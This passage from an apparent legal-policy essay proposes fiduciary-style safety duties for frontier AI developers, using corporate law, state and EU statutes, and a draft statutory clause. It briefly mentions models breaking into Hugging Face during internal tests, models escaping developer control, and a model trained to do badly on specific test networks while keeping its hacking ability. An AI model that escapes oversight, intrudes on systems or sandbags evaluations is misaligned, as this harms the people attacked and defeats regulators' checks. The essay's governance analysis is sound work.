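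These cases are encouraging for AI safety because model safety is as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. A board that never discussed model safety would be taking a legal risk. But a board could probably satisfy the test by setting up a committee, receiving reports and responding to the serious ones, even if the company's precautions were mediocre.

The duty also protects the company rather than the patient. Shareholders usually bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company. Boeing's directors settled one such claim for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, while the passengers' families had to bring their own cases.

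In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder's claim that Meta's directors must avoid activities that damage the economy, even when Meta profits from them. The shareholder, James McRitchie, argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so they lose overall if one company makes money this way. The court held that directors owe their duties to investors as owners of the particular company they serve.

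So the directors of an AI developer have a duty to prevent the hospital attack only to the extent that it threatens their own company, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If nobody could trace the attack to their model, the threat to the company might be very small.

If a statute with civil penalties required the company to follow its safety strategy, failing to do so would be a breach of law by the company, which directors can't knowingly permit. Ignoring repeated breaches could then become the kind of bad faith that creates liability under *Caremark*. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) describes a similar effect from the European Union's AI Act. The Act's requirements for oversight and documentation raise what people can reasonably expect of directors, even though it does not regulate boards directly. The paper is about companies that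 use AI, and the effect might well be stronger for companies that train it.

### Companies with a public purpose

A company can also change its own rules so that its directors consider outsiders' interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding documents. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

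The patient is clearly materially affected, but she can't sue to enforce the balance. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue. They generally need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, if the company is on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. Even they would find it hard to challenge directors who made an informed and disinterested decision. The law permits directors to put safety ahead of profit in a particular case but doesn't require it.

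Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust because a board elected by investors might not use that freedom. The company's outside lawyers described the original terms for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in October 2023. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually a majority of three. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors for one-year terms after consulting the company. Trustees can request information from Anthropic, which may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information.

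A majority of the board has a lot of power because it can replace the chief executive. But the lawyers also describe a "failsafe" for investors that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time. The company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust in court, but the public can't.

The Trust has no beneficiaries because it is a "purpose trust", a form Delaware allows in which trustees pursue an aim instead of benefiting particular people. This avoids having to list everyone whom AI might affect, but it also means that nobody outside the company and its investors has a right to complain if the trustees do their job badly.

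OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and American state attorneys general supervise charitable assets on behalf of the public. To restructure its business, OpenAI therefore needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose the plan, subject to conditions.

Under the plan, the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the business, together with the power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general's conditions included these:

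- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation can require the company to take precautions, including halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company.
- The attorneys general must receive notice of significant changes to the governance arrangements.

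The condition about the directors goes well beyond what an ordinary public benefit corporation has to do. For one class of decisions, the directors may not balance competing interests, so they still owe something very close to a duty of loyalty. If OpenAI's directors knew that a model could help people attack hospitals, they could not justify releasing it by saying that a competitor was about to take their customers.

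The conditions still leave gaps. The committee's power to halt a release would not help with damage a model causes during the company's own tests, as in the Hugging Face breach. The conditions also exist because OpenAI used to be a charity and needed the states' cooperation. Alphabet, which owns Google, never needed similar cooperation from an attorney general, so a law for the whole industry can't rely on each company having a history like OpenAI's.

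### The public

A statute could instead require the developer to protect the public and let only the state enforce that duty. The duty would then cover a hospital patient because the model could hurt her, whether or not she had a relationship with the company. The developer would have to consider attacks on hospitals when writing its strategy, and a regulator could act if it didn't.

California came close to adopting such a duty in 2024, but its governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says the bill would have required frontier developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain events that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sought money for critical harms that resulted from a developer's failure.

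The attack on the patient's hospital would probably have been too small to count under SB 1047. The bill also allowed damages only after harm had occurred, whereas the trustee-style duty would let the state seek a penalty before anyone was hurt. A drafter who wanted to protect the patient would need to lower the threshold or define the risk by the kind of attack a model makes possible, since the same weakness might affect one hospital or hundreds.

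State enforcement, as in pension law, avoids relying on lawsuits by people who may have lost little or can't prove what caused their loss. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that users of AI agents would rarely notice a breach, whereas a regulator can investigate on everyone's behalf.

The disadvantage is that the patient gets none of the penalty, so she would still have to sue the hospital, the developer or the criminals under ordinary law. The statute should at least make clear that complying with it does not take away her right to sue. She would also depend on the regulator having the staff and political support to bring a case, and could do little if it chose not to.

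A model developed in California could be used to attack a hospital in Adelaide. An Australian regulator would want to protect Australians, but a Californian one might have no mandate to. If each country's law protected only its own residents, developers could owe separate duties to the public in many countries. They could meet most of these duties with the same precautions, because a model that is good at attacking Australian hospitals is presumably also good at attacking Canadian ones.

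A duty to the public can include almost all of the duty of prudence, because a developer can act competently, investigate risks and update its precautions without knowing the names of the people it is protecting. But such a duty can include little of the duty of loyalty, because people disagree about what they want from AI and the developer has no single interest to put first.

Under Lange's treatment of conflicts, a complete duty of loyalty would require a fiduciary to eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. If that is impossible, the fiduciary must neutralise the conflict so that it does not affect the fiduciary's judgment, and if it can't do that either, it must stop the activity. Selling a powerful model always creates some conflict between revenue and public safety, so the rule, taken literally, might require companies to stop selling frontier models. A legislature could decide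 to require that, but it should do so only deliberately.

The law could still adopt some of the measures Lange suggests for neutralising conflicts. The company could separate its safety testers from its sales staff and record why it made important decisions. A statute could also apply the rule from OpenAI's conditions to a few defined decisions. These measures would make it harder for commercial pressure to influence safety work, although the developer would remain a business.

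### Whether it would still be fiduciary

There is a good argument that a developer's duty to avoid harming the public is ordinary safety regulation rather than a fiduciary duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues hold that loyalty underpins every relationship the law recognises as fiduciary, and Marks calls it fiduciary law's most distinctive duty. Fiduciaries also usually owe their duties to particular people who have entrusted something to them. A driver, for example, must take care not to hit pedestrians but is not their fiduciary.

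The name might also encourage the kind of complacency that concerns Khan and Pozen. A legislature could tell voters that AI companies had become trustees for humanity when it had only required them to write and follow a document.

The counterargument is that the law already recognises trusts that no beneficiary can sue to enforce. If a charitable trust exists to relieve poverty in a city, an individual poor person usually cannot demand money from it, and the attorney general enforces it for the public. Its managers are still trustees because they hold power for a purpose other than their own benefit. A legislature could similarly decide that whoever controls a sufficiently dangerous technology must exercise some of that control for everyone. The American pension statute also shows that legislation can make someone a fiduciary for only some of their activities.

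The sceptics are probably right. Charitable trustees manage assets that someone dedicated to the charity, and they can't keep the profits, while a frontier developer built its models with its investors' money to sell access to them. The duty takes a method from trust law for supervising someone who knows more than their supervisor, and that method works without the full trustee relationship.

The disagreement does matter for drafting. If a statute called developers "fiduciaries", a court might reasonably read a broad duty of loyalty into it, and the developer and regulator could spend years arguing about what that duty required. It would be safer to leave the word out and state each obligation directly.

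### Regulating the company

Besides identifying whom it protects, the statute has to specify who owes the duty. Laws on frontier AI often begin by defining the models they cover. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations to train, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should identify the large companies at the frontier instead. The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which could improve its answers by spending more computing time on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. The attackers in the hospital case would care more about how well the model writes code than how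 much it cost to train.

A law that applied to models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Some risks don't come from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of an employee who sabotages a company's safety systems and a foreign government that steals a method for training powerful models. A company-wide safety strategy can address these risks, which a rule attached to a particular model would miss.

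They compare this with finance. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. Medicines are easier to regulate separately because a medicine that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through something its manufacturer does later. Frontier models are more like the bank's products, since the developer keeps changing and running them. In pension law, APRA also supervises the trustee and does not approve every investment.

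Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on relevant AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. The threshold would spare small companies the cost of complying, and the regulator could concentrate its few experts where they are most useful.

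A developer might try to avoid the threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious in so small an industry. The statute should explicitly treat related companies as one and apply the duty to the whole group, so that a parent company can't leave the duty with a subsidiary that has no money.

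A spending threshold is less useful if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. Criminals might then attack a hospital with a model from a company that spends $50 million a year, and the duty would not apply to that company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They still want special rules for the frontier, because new dangers are likely to appear there first, and they think society would also have to invest heavily in making important systems harder to attack.

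Even for a single attack, several companies may have had some control. Suppose the criminals used a small start-up's coding agent, which ran on a frontier developer's model and connected to a third company's software. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all influence how an agent behaves, so the duty of loyalty does not belong with any one of them. For duties owed to users, Lange would assign each duty to whoever has the relevant control. If the same rule applied here, the frontier developer would answer for training and testing the model, and the start-up for the safeguards it added or removed.

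This division will sometimes be hard to apply. Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of supervising someone who acts for you may not work for AI agents, which operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. It may be impossible to establish afterwards which company's choice led to the attack. That is a reason to give the developer duties it must carry out beforehand, when it is still clear which tests are its job.

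### Directors and officers

If only the company owes the duty, its shareholders bear the cost of any penalty, while the directors who approved a poor strategy might keep their positions and fees. Directors would take the duty more seriously if they were personally responsible for it. Australian pension law already makes directors personally responsible to some extent, by giving the directors of a trustee company their own covenants.

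It would also bring back Khan and Pozen's objection in a stronger form. Tuch's answer depends partly on the company and its directors owing different duties, but here the directors would personally owe one duty to the public and another to shareholders. His other point would still hold, since directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. But the law would be unclear for many decisions, and directors would have to guess whose interests came first. OpenAI's conditions avoid this by setting the priority in advance, and a statute could do the same.

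Many directors also work part-time and rely on managers to tell them what is happening. Holding them responsible for a failed test they had never heard about would be unfair and might deter sensible people from joining the board. It would be more reasonable to hold them responsible for things they can do, such as approving the strategy, asking for regular reports on it and responding to warnings. This would resemble the *Caremark* duty, except that a regulator could enforce it for the public and would not have to prove bad faith.

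The last option is to place the duty on a named officer. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board as one requirement a law could impose, though they don't endorse any particular set of requirements. Such an officer would have much more direct knowledge of the company's work than a part-time director. There is also precedent for giving officers personal duties. Steinberg (2023) cites a Delaware judgment holding that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors.

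A named officer can easily be blamed for decisions she doesn't control. If the chief executive can overrule her and release the model, it makes little sense to punish her for the release. A law that created the position would have to give her access to test results, the right to speak to the board without the chief executive present, and some protection against dismissal for delivering bad news. It might also let her delay a release until the board had considered her objections.

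The main duty should fall on the company, because it owns the models, employs the people who understand them and can pay a substantial penalty. Directors and the named officer could have narrower duties. If the officer told the board that a model could break into hospital computer systems, and the board released it without discussing her report, the company would be responsible for failing to follow its strategy and the directors for ignoring the warning. If she had hidden the test result from the board, she would be responsible for that.

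## What the safety strategy would have to contain

A clause for frontier developers could list matters to consider, as Australian pension law does for trustees' investments. The matters would need to be different, and developers would also have to state in writing when they will stop, which pension trustees don't have to do.

### A model clause

A statute could set out the contents like this:

A frontier developer would need a written safety strategy covering every frontier model it trains, uses or supplies. The strategy would have to assess the risk that these models will cause severe harm, or help someone to cause it, including through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks, whether or not a person directs them; serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; and a model escaping the developer's control. In assessing these risks and choosing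 safeguards, the developer would have to consider all relevant matters, including what each model can do and how reliable the tests of its abilities are; who can get access to the model's weights, and whether the developer could withdraw them; how well the developer protects its models and systems against theft and sabotage; how it uses its models internally; and how it supplies them, to whom, and with what tools. For each risk, the strategy would have to state which safeguards the developer has chosen, which obvious alternatives it has rejected, and why. It would also have to state which test results or events will make the developer stop training, using or supplying a model, who will make that decision, and what must change before the developer resumes.

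A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or permission, so paragraph (3)(b) often affects the strategy more than anything else on the list.

Paragraph (3)(d) is there because a developer can do damage with a model it has never released. OpenAI was running its own models in a test when they broke into Hugging Face. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, also treats internal use as a kind of deployment, on the grounds that dangerous abilities can appear in a company's internal models before the public can use them.

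The record of reasons in paragraph (4) comes from the retirement income covenant, but paragraph (4) also requires the company to record the alternatives it rejected. A company can nearly always give a reason for the safeguard it chose, but may find it harder to explain why it rejected a better one that would have delayed the launch by a month.

Paragraph (5) needs specific answers, such as "If the model breaks into more than 10 of our 50 practice networks with its safeguards on, the safety officer will delay its release." Someone else could then look at the results and see whether the officer should have acted, which would not be possible with "We will pause if the model seems too dangerous." Deciding this early also helps, since stopping gets harder once the company has announced a launch date.

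ARI's blueprint would likewise put stopping conditions in every developer's framework. It adds that a developer should halt while there is a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate. This is probably too broad, because almost every safeguard has a critic. Limiting the rule to disputes that the regulator raises would keep most of its value.

### What existing laws require

Three American states and the European Union already require something similar, although they differ on which companies have to do it.

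The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers must write a safety framework, meaning those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

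New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, ended up with the same two thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, places duties on both developers and the outside evaluators who examine their models.

The EU AI Act, enacted in June 2024, sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. If a model took at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, its developer must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If it took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or if the European AI Office designates a smaller model, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of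 Practice gives the details.

The European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> clearly covers many more models than the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. CSIS found that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the two. These are outside estimates, so the true numbers are probably higher.

| Matter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
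|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control; loss of control | Same main categories | Same main categories | These and risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Similar | Similar | Broader, including environmental harm and disruption of infrastructure |
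| Abilities | Describe the thresholds and tests for dangerous abilities | Assess the model's risks | Assess the model's risks | Evaluate the model and assess its risks |
| Security | Describe how it protects unreleased weights | Include security measures | Include security measures | Protect the model against cyberattacks |
| Safeguards | Describe how it applies them | Plan and apply them | Plan and apply them | Mitigate the risks |
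| Stopping | Describe how it reviews risks before release or extensive internal use | No duty to build in a full shutdown | No duty to build in a full shutdown | No duty to build in a full shutdown |

SB 53 is the closest of these to the model clause. It requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to ten matters, including internal use and the risk that an AI model will get around human oversight. The model clause omits some of these, such as responding to incidents and following national and international standards, but a legislature could add them without much difficulty.

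The model clause goes further than SB 53 in three ways. Under SB 53, a developer must justify material changes to its framework and anything it redacts from the published version, but need not give reasons for its original choice of safeguards. It must describe how it reviews risks before a release, but need not say what result would prevent the release. It must also protect unreleased weights, but need not separately assess whether releasing them would be wise.

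California's definition of catastrophic risk also has a gap. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the attack would probably not qualify, however many patients died. The model clause closes this gap with the words "whether or not a person directs them".

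A federal bill would also close most of this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which two members introduced in July, includes help with a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. Its framework requirement covers developers that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This test is better than California's at covering a young company that has spent heavily and earned little.

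The bill's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The July version would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal law, but she had not yet published the new text. Under that version, a state could add requirements like those in the model clause.

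### One clause, two strategies

Suppose Developer A sells access to a model that runs on A's own computers. The model is very good at hacking and broke into 30 of 50 practice networks in A's tests. Developer B wants to publish the weights of its model so anyone can download it. B's model broke into only 8 of the same 50 networks. Both companies have to write a strategy under the model clause, and both identify attacks on hospitals as a serious risk.

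A can see what its customers are doing and can cut them off. Its strategy might therefore say that the public version will refuse advanced hacking requests, that security firms can use a more capable version after an identity check, and that staff will watch for accounts that appear to be probing other people's networks. A considered removing the hacking skills altogether but rejected this because hospital security staff can use the model to find weaknesses before criminals do, and it records that reason.

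These safeguards work only while A controls the weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without the identity checks or the monitoring, so A has to spend a lot on security. A's stopping condition is to suspend public access if testers get past the refusals in more than 2 of 100 attempts, or if A discovers that someone has used an account to break into a real network.

Refusals would reduce the risk from B's model much less. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, and B can't see them do it. B would therefore learn little about the risk by testing the model as it intends to publish it. It has to test what an attacker could turn the model into, so its staff train a copy on hacking examples and give it the usual hacking tools. The modified copy breaks into 21 of the 50 networks.

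B can't fix a mistake after publication, so it needs its safeguards in place beforehand. It might remove hacking material from the training data, publish a smaller model, or offer the model on its own computers for three months before deciding whether to publish the weights. Under its stopping condition, B won't publish if a modified copy can break into more than 10 networks. The test result was 21, so B has to keep the weights to itself for now.

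So A may sell the stronger model while B may not publish the weaker one. This could seem unfair, since B might have good reasons to publish. A hospital could run B's model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and outside researchers could study it in detail. B can include these reasons in its strategy, but under the clause it must also consider that it couldn't withdraw the weights after publishing them.

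Some parts of the two strategies would be nearly identical. Both companies let their models attack practice networks, and either model might get out and attack a real one. Both companies would need to isolate the tests from the internet and have someone ready to shut them down.

Existing laws might treat the companies very differently. If B gives its model away and earns $300 million a year from other products, SB 53 does not require it to have a framework, because its revenue is below $500 million. If its model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, B would not even count as a frontier developer in California but would have the full set of duties in the EU. The trustee-style duty should cover B in either case if its models are dangerous enough, which is another reason not to rely on revenue or computing power alone.

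### Having a strategy, following it, and its being good enough

The model clause tells a developer what to write about, but it doesn't yet tell the developer how safe it has to be. Suppose A's strategy on cyberattacks had instead been this:

> Before each release, two employees will spend one afternoon trying to make the model help with a cyberattack. If they succeed, the safety officer will decide whether to release the model.

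Suppose a developer has a safety strategy with a test, a safeguard and a condition for stopping, and follows it exactly. Two employees spend an afternoon on the test and succeed, and the safety officer decides to go ahead after a minute's thought. The strategy is still inadequate, because two people can't test much in an afternoon and the officer can approve anything.

A regulator would need different evidence to check each of these things. It can find out whether A has a strategy by asking for a copy. To find out whether A followed it, the regulator would compare the document with A's records, such as the test logs and the officer's decision. A's paperwork alone can't show whether the strategy is adequate, because the regulator also has to know how dangerous the model is, what other safeguards were available, and how much risk the law allows.

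ARI's blueprint similarly distinguishes "compliance assurance", which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from "adequacy assurance", which checks whether the framework meets the government's minimum standards. ARI would eventually let approved private firms help with compliance but would always leave adequacy to the government, because how much safety is enough is a question of public policy. This seems right, though the two can overlap. An inspector checking whether A did a "thorough" test, for example, has to decide what counts as thorough.

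### Does any law require adequacy?

If ARI was right to claim in July 2026 that no law or proposal requires adequacy, the afternoon test above could be legal everywhere.

The claim appears to be right about California. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The law mentions "adequacy" only where it requires the developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards. The legislature also declared that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it put this in the findings that explain why it passed the law, not among the developer's duties.

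New York and Illinois are probably similar. CSIS describes their laws as light-touch requirements much like California's, although Illinois also requires outside evaluation.

ARI's claim is weakest when applied to the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a developer of one of the most powerful models must mitigate the risks as well as describe how it would do so. A developer that did almost nothing would struggle to argue that it had mitigated them. However, CSIS points out that the Act's obligations are broadly worded and come with no details of how to comply, so a developer can't easily tell how much mitigation is enough. The EU arguably has an adequacy requirement without a clear standard. ARI was writing about what Congress should do and may only have had American laws in mind.

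The federal bill is a closer case. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows that the term was already in a June discussion draft, so ARI could have known about this idea in July.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months to hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's frameworks and safeguards reach that level and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it had responded or planned to respond, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether this was enough.

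If the opinion is "no", the bill imposes few consequences. The developer can face penalties for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or not submitting the reports, but the section on verification does not make it a separate violation to fall short of the acceptable level or to reject the verifier's recommendations. If the shortfall creates an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must alert the Secretary of Commerce, who can order the developer to restrict or suspend the model. Without such a risk, a developer could respond to every report on time, publish the verifier's criticism, and continue without fixing the shortfall.

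Federal regulations might fill this gap. The bill requires a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for frameworks and to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action". The official might use these powers to make developers follow a verifier's recommendations. But the quoted phrase appears in a list of rules about licensing verifiers, so a court might decide that it applies only to verifiers.

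ARI was therefore right that the bill did not clearly require adequacy, but it went too far if it meant that nobody had proposed a way to measure adequacy. The bill provides a measure and assigns someone to apply it, but needs one more sentence to make the result binding.

The blueprint that ARI published the following month does contain a binding requirement. The government would set minimum standards for frameworks in five areas: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each area, a developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. The regulator would update the standards regularly. It could change the technical details but not lower the level of safety.

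The blueprint doesn't settle how safe a developer must be, though. It defines an adequate framework as one that meets whatever standards the government considers adequate. Leaving the details to a regulator is sensible, but Congress would still have to tell the regulator what to aim for. Otherwise the regulator could approve the afternoon test, and a developer that ran it would have complied with the law.

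### Three ways to write the standard

A legislature could add an adequacy standard to the model clause in at least three ways:

- *Reasonable care.* "The developer must take reasonable care to prevent its models from causing severe harm or helping someone to cause it."
- *A stated level of risk.* "The developer must keep the chance that its models contribute to more than 50 deaths below 1 in 10,000 each year."
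- *The best peer.* "The developer's safeguards must be at least as protective as the best that any other frontier developer uses against a similar risk."

Courts have the most experience with reasonable care. A judge would ask what the developer knew or should have known, what else it could have done, and how much that would have cost. Suppose A decided not to hire a monitoring team that would have cost $20 million a year. If the team would have cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion cyberattack from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it would have prevented $50 million of expected damage a year, and A should probably have hired it. If the team would have cut the chance only from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it would have prevented $5 million of expected damage a year, and A's decision looks defensible.

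The judge would have to choose between these estimates, probably after hearing from experts who disagreed by a factor of ten. This is the main weakness of reasonable care, though its main strength is that the judge doesn't always need an exact figure. For example, almost any expert would say that testing a powerful hacking model for only one afternoon is careless.

Nobody could currently prove that a developer had met a stated limit on risk, even though such a limit seems more precise. Suppose the legal limit were a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year. A developer whose true risk was 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit, would still have about a 90 per cent chance of operating for ten years without a disaster. The court would therefore have to rely on a forecast, whether the developer's or someone else's, and a small change in its assumptions could change the result from legal to illegal.

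The legislature could avoid this by setting a limit on something measurable. For example, it could require that a model break into no more than 5 of 50 specified networks with its safeguards on. A court could decide such a case from the test logs. But the rule would work only as well as the test, and it would need constant updating. A developer could also train its model to do badly on those networks while leaving it able to break into others.

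The FRONTIER Act definition sets a different kind of risk limit, one that rises with the model's benefits. If "outweigh" means comparing expected values, a model could pass despite an alarming risk of catastrophe. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass if the developer refused to spend $1 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk and prevent $5 billion of expected damage. A reasonable care standard would require the safeguard.

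The definition also lets benefits to some people offset deaths among others. Governments often make such trade-offs, for example when they set speed limits, but they don't usually hire a private company to make them.

The best-peer standard is appealing because it requires only precautions that another company has shown to be possible. If one developer finds a better way to detect criminal customers, the others have to match it. ARI's blueprint adopts part of this idea: a developer that demonstrates a stronger measure could prompt the government to raise the minimum for everyone. But the blueprint would not limit requirements to what the industry already does.

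A court would also have trouble identifying the best peer. The most important safeguards are often secret, and the company that has them may not want to explain them in a competitor's trial. Even with full information, the court would have to decide whether a company that tests for longer is better than one with tighter security.

Developer B is an especially hard case for this standard because A monitors its customers, but B can't monitor people who have downloaded its weights. B could argue that A isn't a real peer and that the court should compare B only with other companies that publish weights. If the court agrees, the companies taking the greatest risk get the lowest standard. If it disagrees, B can't publish any model for which monitoring is important. The wording "a similar risk" suggests that A does count as a peer, because the danger to the hospital is similar in both cases, but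 a statute should make this explicit.

The best choice is probably reasonable care as the general standard, with the other two in supporting roles. The model clause could then end with this:

> (6) The developer must take reasonable care to ensure that its safeguards are adequate to the risks. In deciding whether it has done so, a court:
> (a) must consider what other frontier developers do about similar risks;
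> (b) must find that the developer did not take reasonable care if it exceeded a limit the regulator has set for a particular test; and
> (c) must not excuse the lack of a safeguard on the ground that the developer's way of supplying the model made it impossible.

Paragraph (c) would not ban open weights. If the modified copy of B's model had broken into only 3 of the 50 networks, B could reasonably publish the model without monitoring, because there would be little to monitor. With a result of 21, B would have to make the model safer or supply it another way.

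## When the strategy is reviewed and who checks it

Developer B's rule is not to publish a model that breaks into more than 10 of 50 practice networks. The rule works only while those networks resemble real ones. If hospitals change their software, or the next model breaks into all 50 within minutes, B needs a different rule. Somebody has to review the strategy often enough to catch such changes, and somebody who didn't write it has to check the result.

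### By date or by event

A statute can require a review by a fixed date or after specified events. A fixed date, as in British pension law, makes a missed review easy to prove. Reviews triggered by events are better timed, but someone, usually the developer, has to decide whether such an event has happened.

Existing AI laws use both methods, and none allows more than a year between reviews. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, has the same rule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments follow California's law to address Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the original Act was not specific enough. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice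 also sets a 12-month limit. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the review must come sooner if there is concern that the framework is inadequate or that the developer isn't following it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine review | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least every 12 months | At least yearly |
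| Changes to the framework | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | Same | Keep a changelog with reasons, version number and date | Publish a justification for material changes within 30 days |
| Risks from internal use | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Assess continuously, with tests at trigger points | Send a summary every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
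| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Take incidents into account in the continuous assessment | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

California and New York mostly let developers choose what triggers an update to their frameworks, which must describe any criteria they use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires more. Between full assessments, a developer must run lighter tests at points it has chosen and justified in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power or when more people get access to the model. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far, which gives it a reason to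 prepare safeguards before that model exists.

A new model ability is the most obvious trigger for a review, though often only a test will reveal it. An incident can also trigger a review and is easier to notice, but by then the strategy has already failed.

Changes in internal use are the easiest to overlook. Suppose Developer A's engineers use a model to suggest code and read every suggestion before accepting it. A then lets 500 copies of the model write and install code overnight with nobody reading it. The model has no new ability and nothing has gone wrong yet, but A's strategy on internal use is out of date. ARI would require developers to tell the government every quarter how far AI had taken over their own research, and to report any material change within four business days. The reports would have to include figures an inspector can check, such as the share of the model's work that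 a person examined.

The model clause could combine dates and events like this:

> (7) The developer must review the strategy and send the regulator its findings:
> (a) at least every six months;
> (b) before it gives a model substantially more independence or access in its own work; and
> (c) within 14 days after it learns, or should have learned, that a model has an ability the strategy does not address, has escaped the developer's control, or has entered a system without permission, whether or not anyone was harmed.

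Under paragraph (b), the review comes before the change because A decides when to make it. A cannot avoid a review under paragraph (c) by not looking, because that paragraph includes the words "should have learned".

### How much can change in a year

Six months is a short interval by the standards of company law, but AI models improve quickly. The research group METR measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, said that this length was doubling roughly every four months. In May, the UK AI Security Institute had calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

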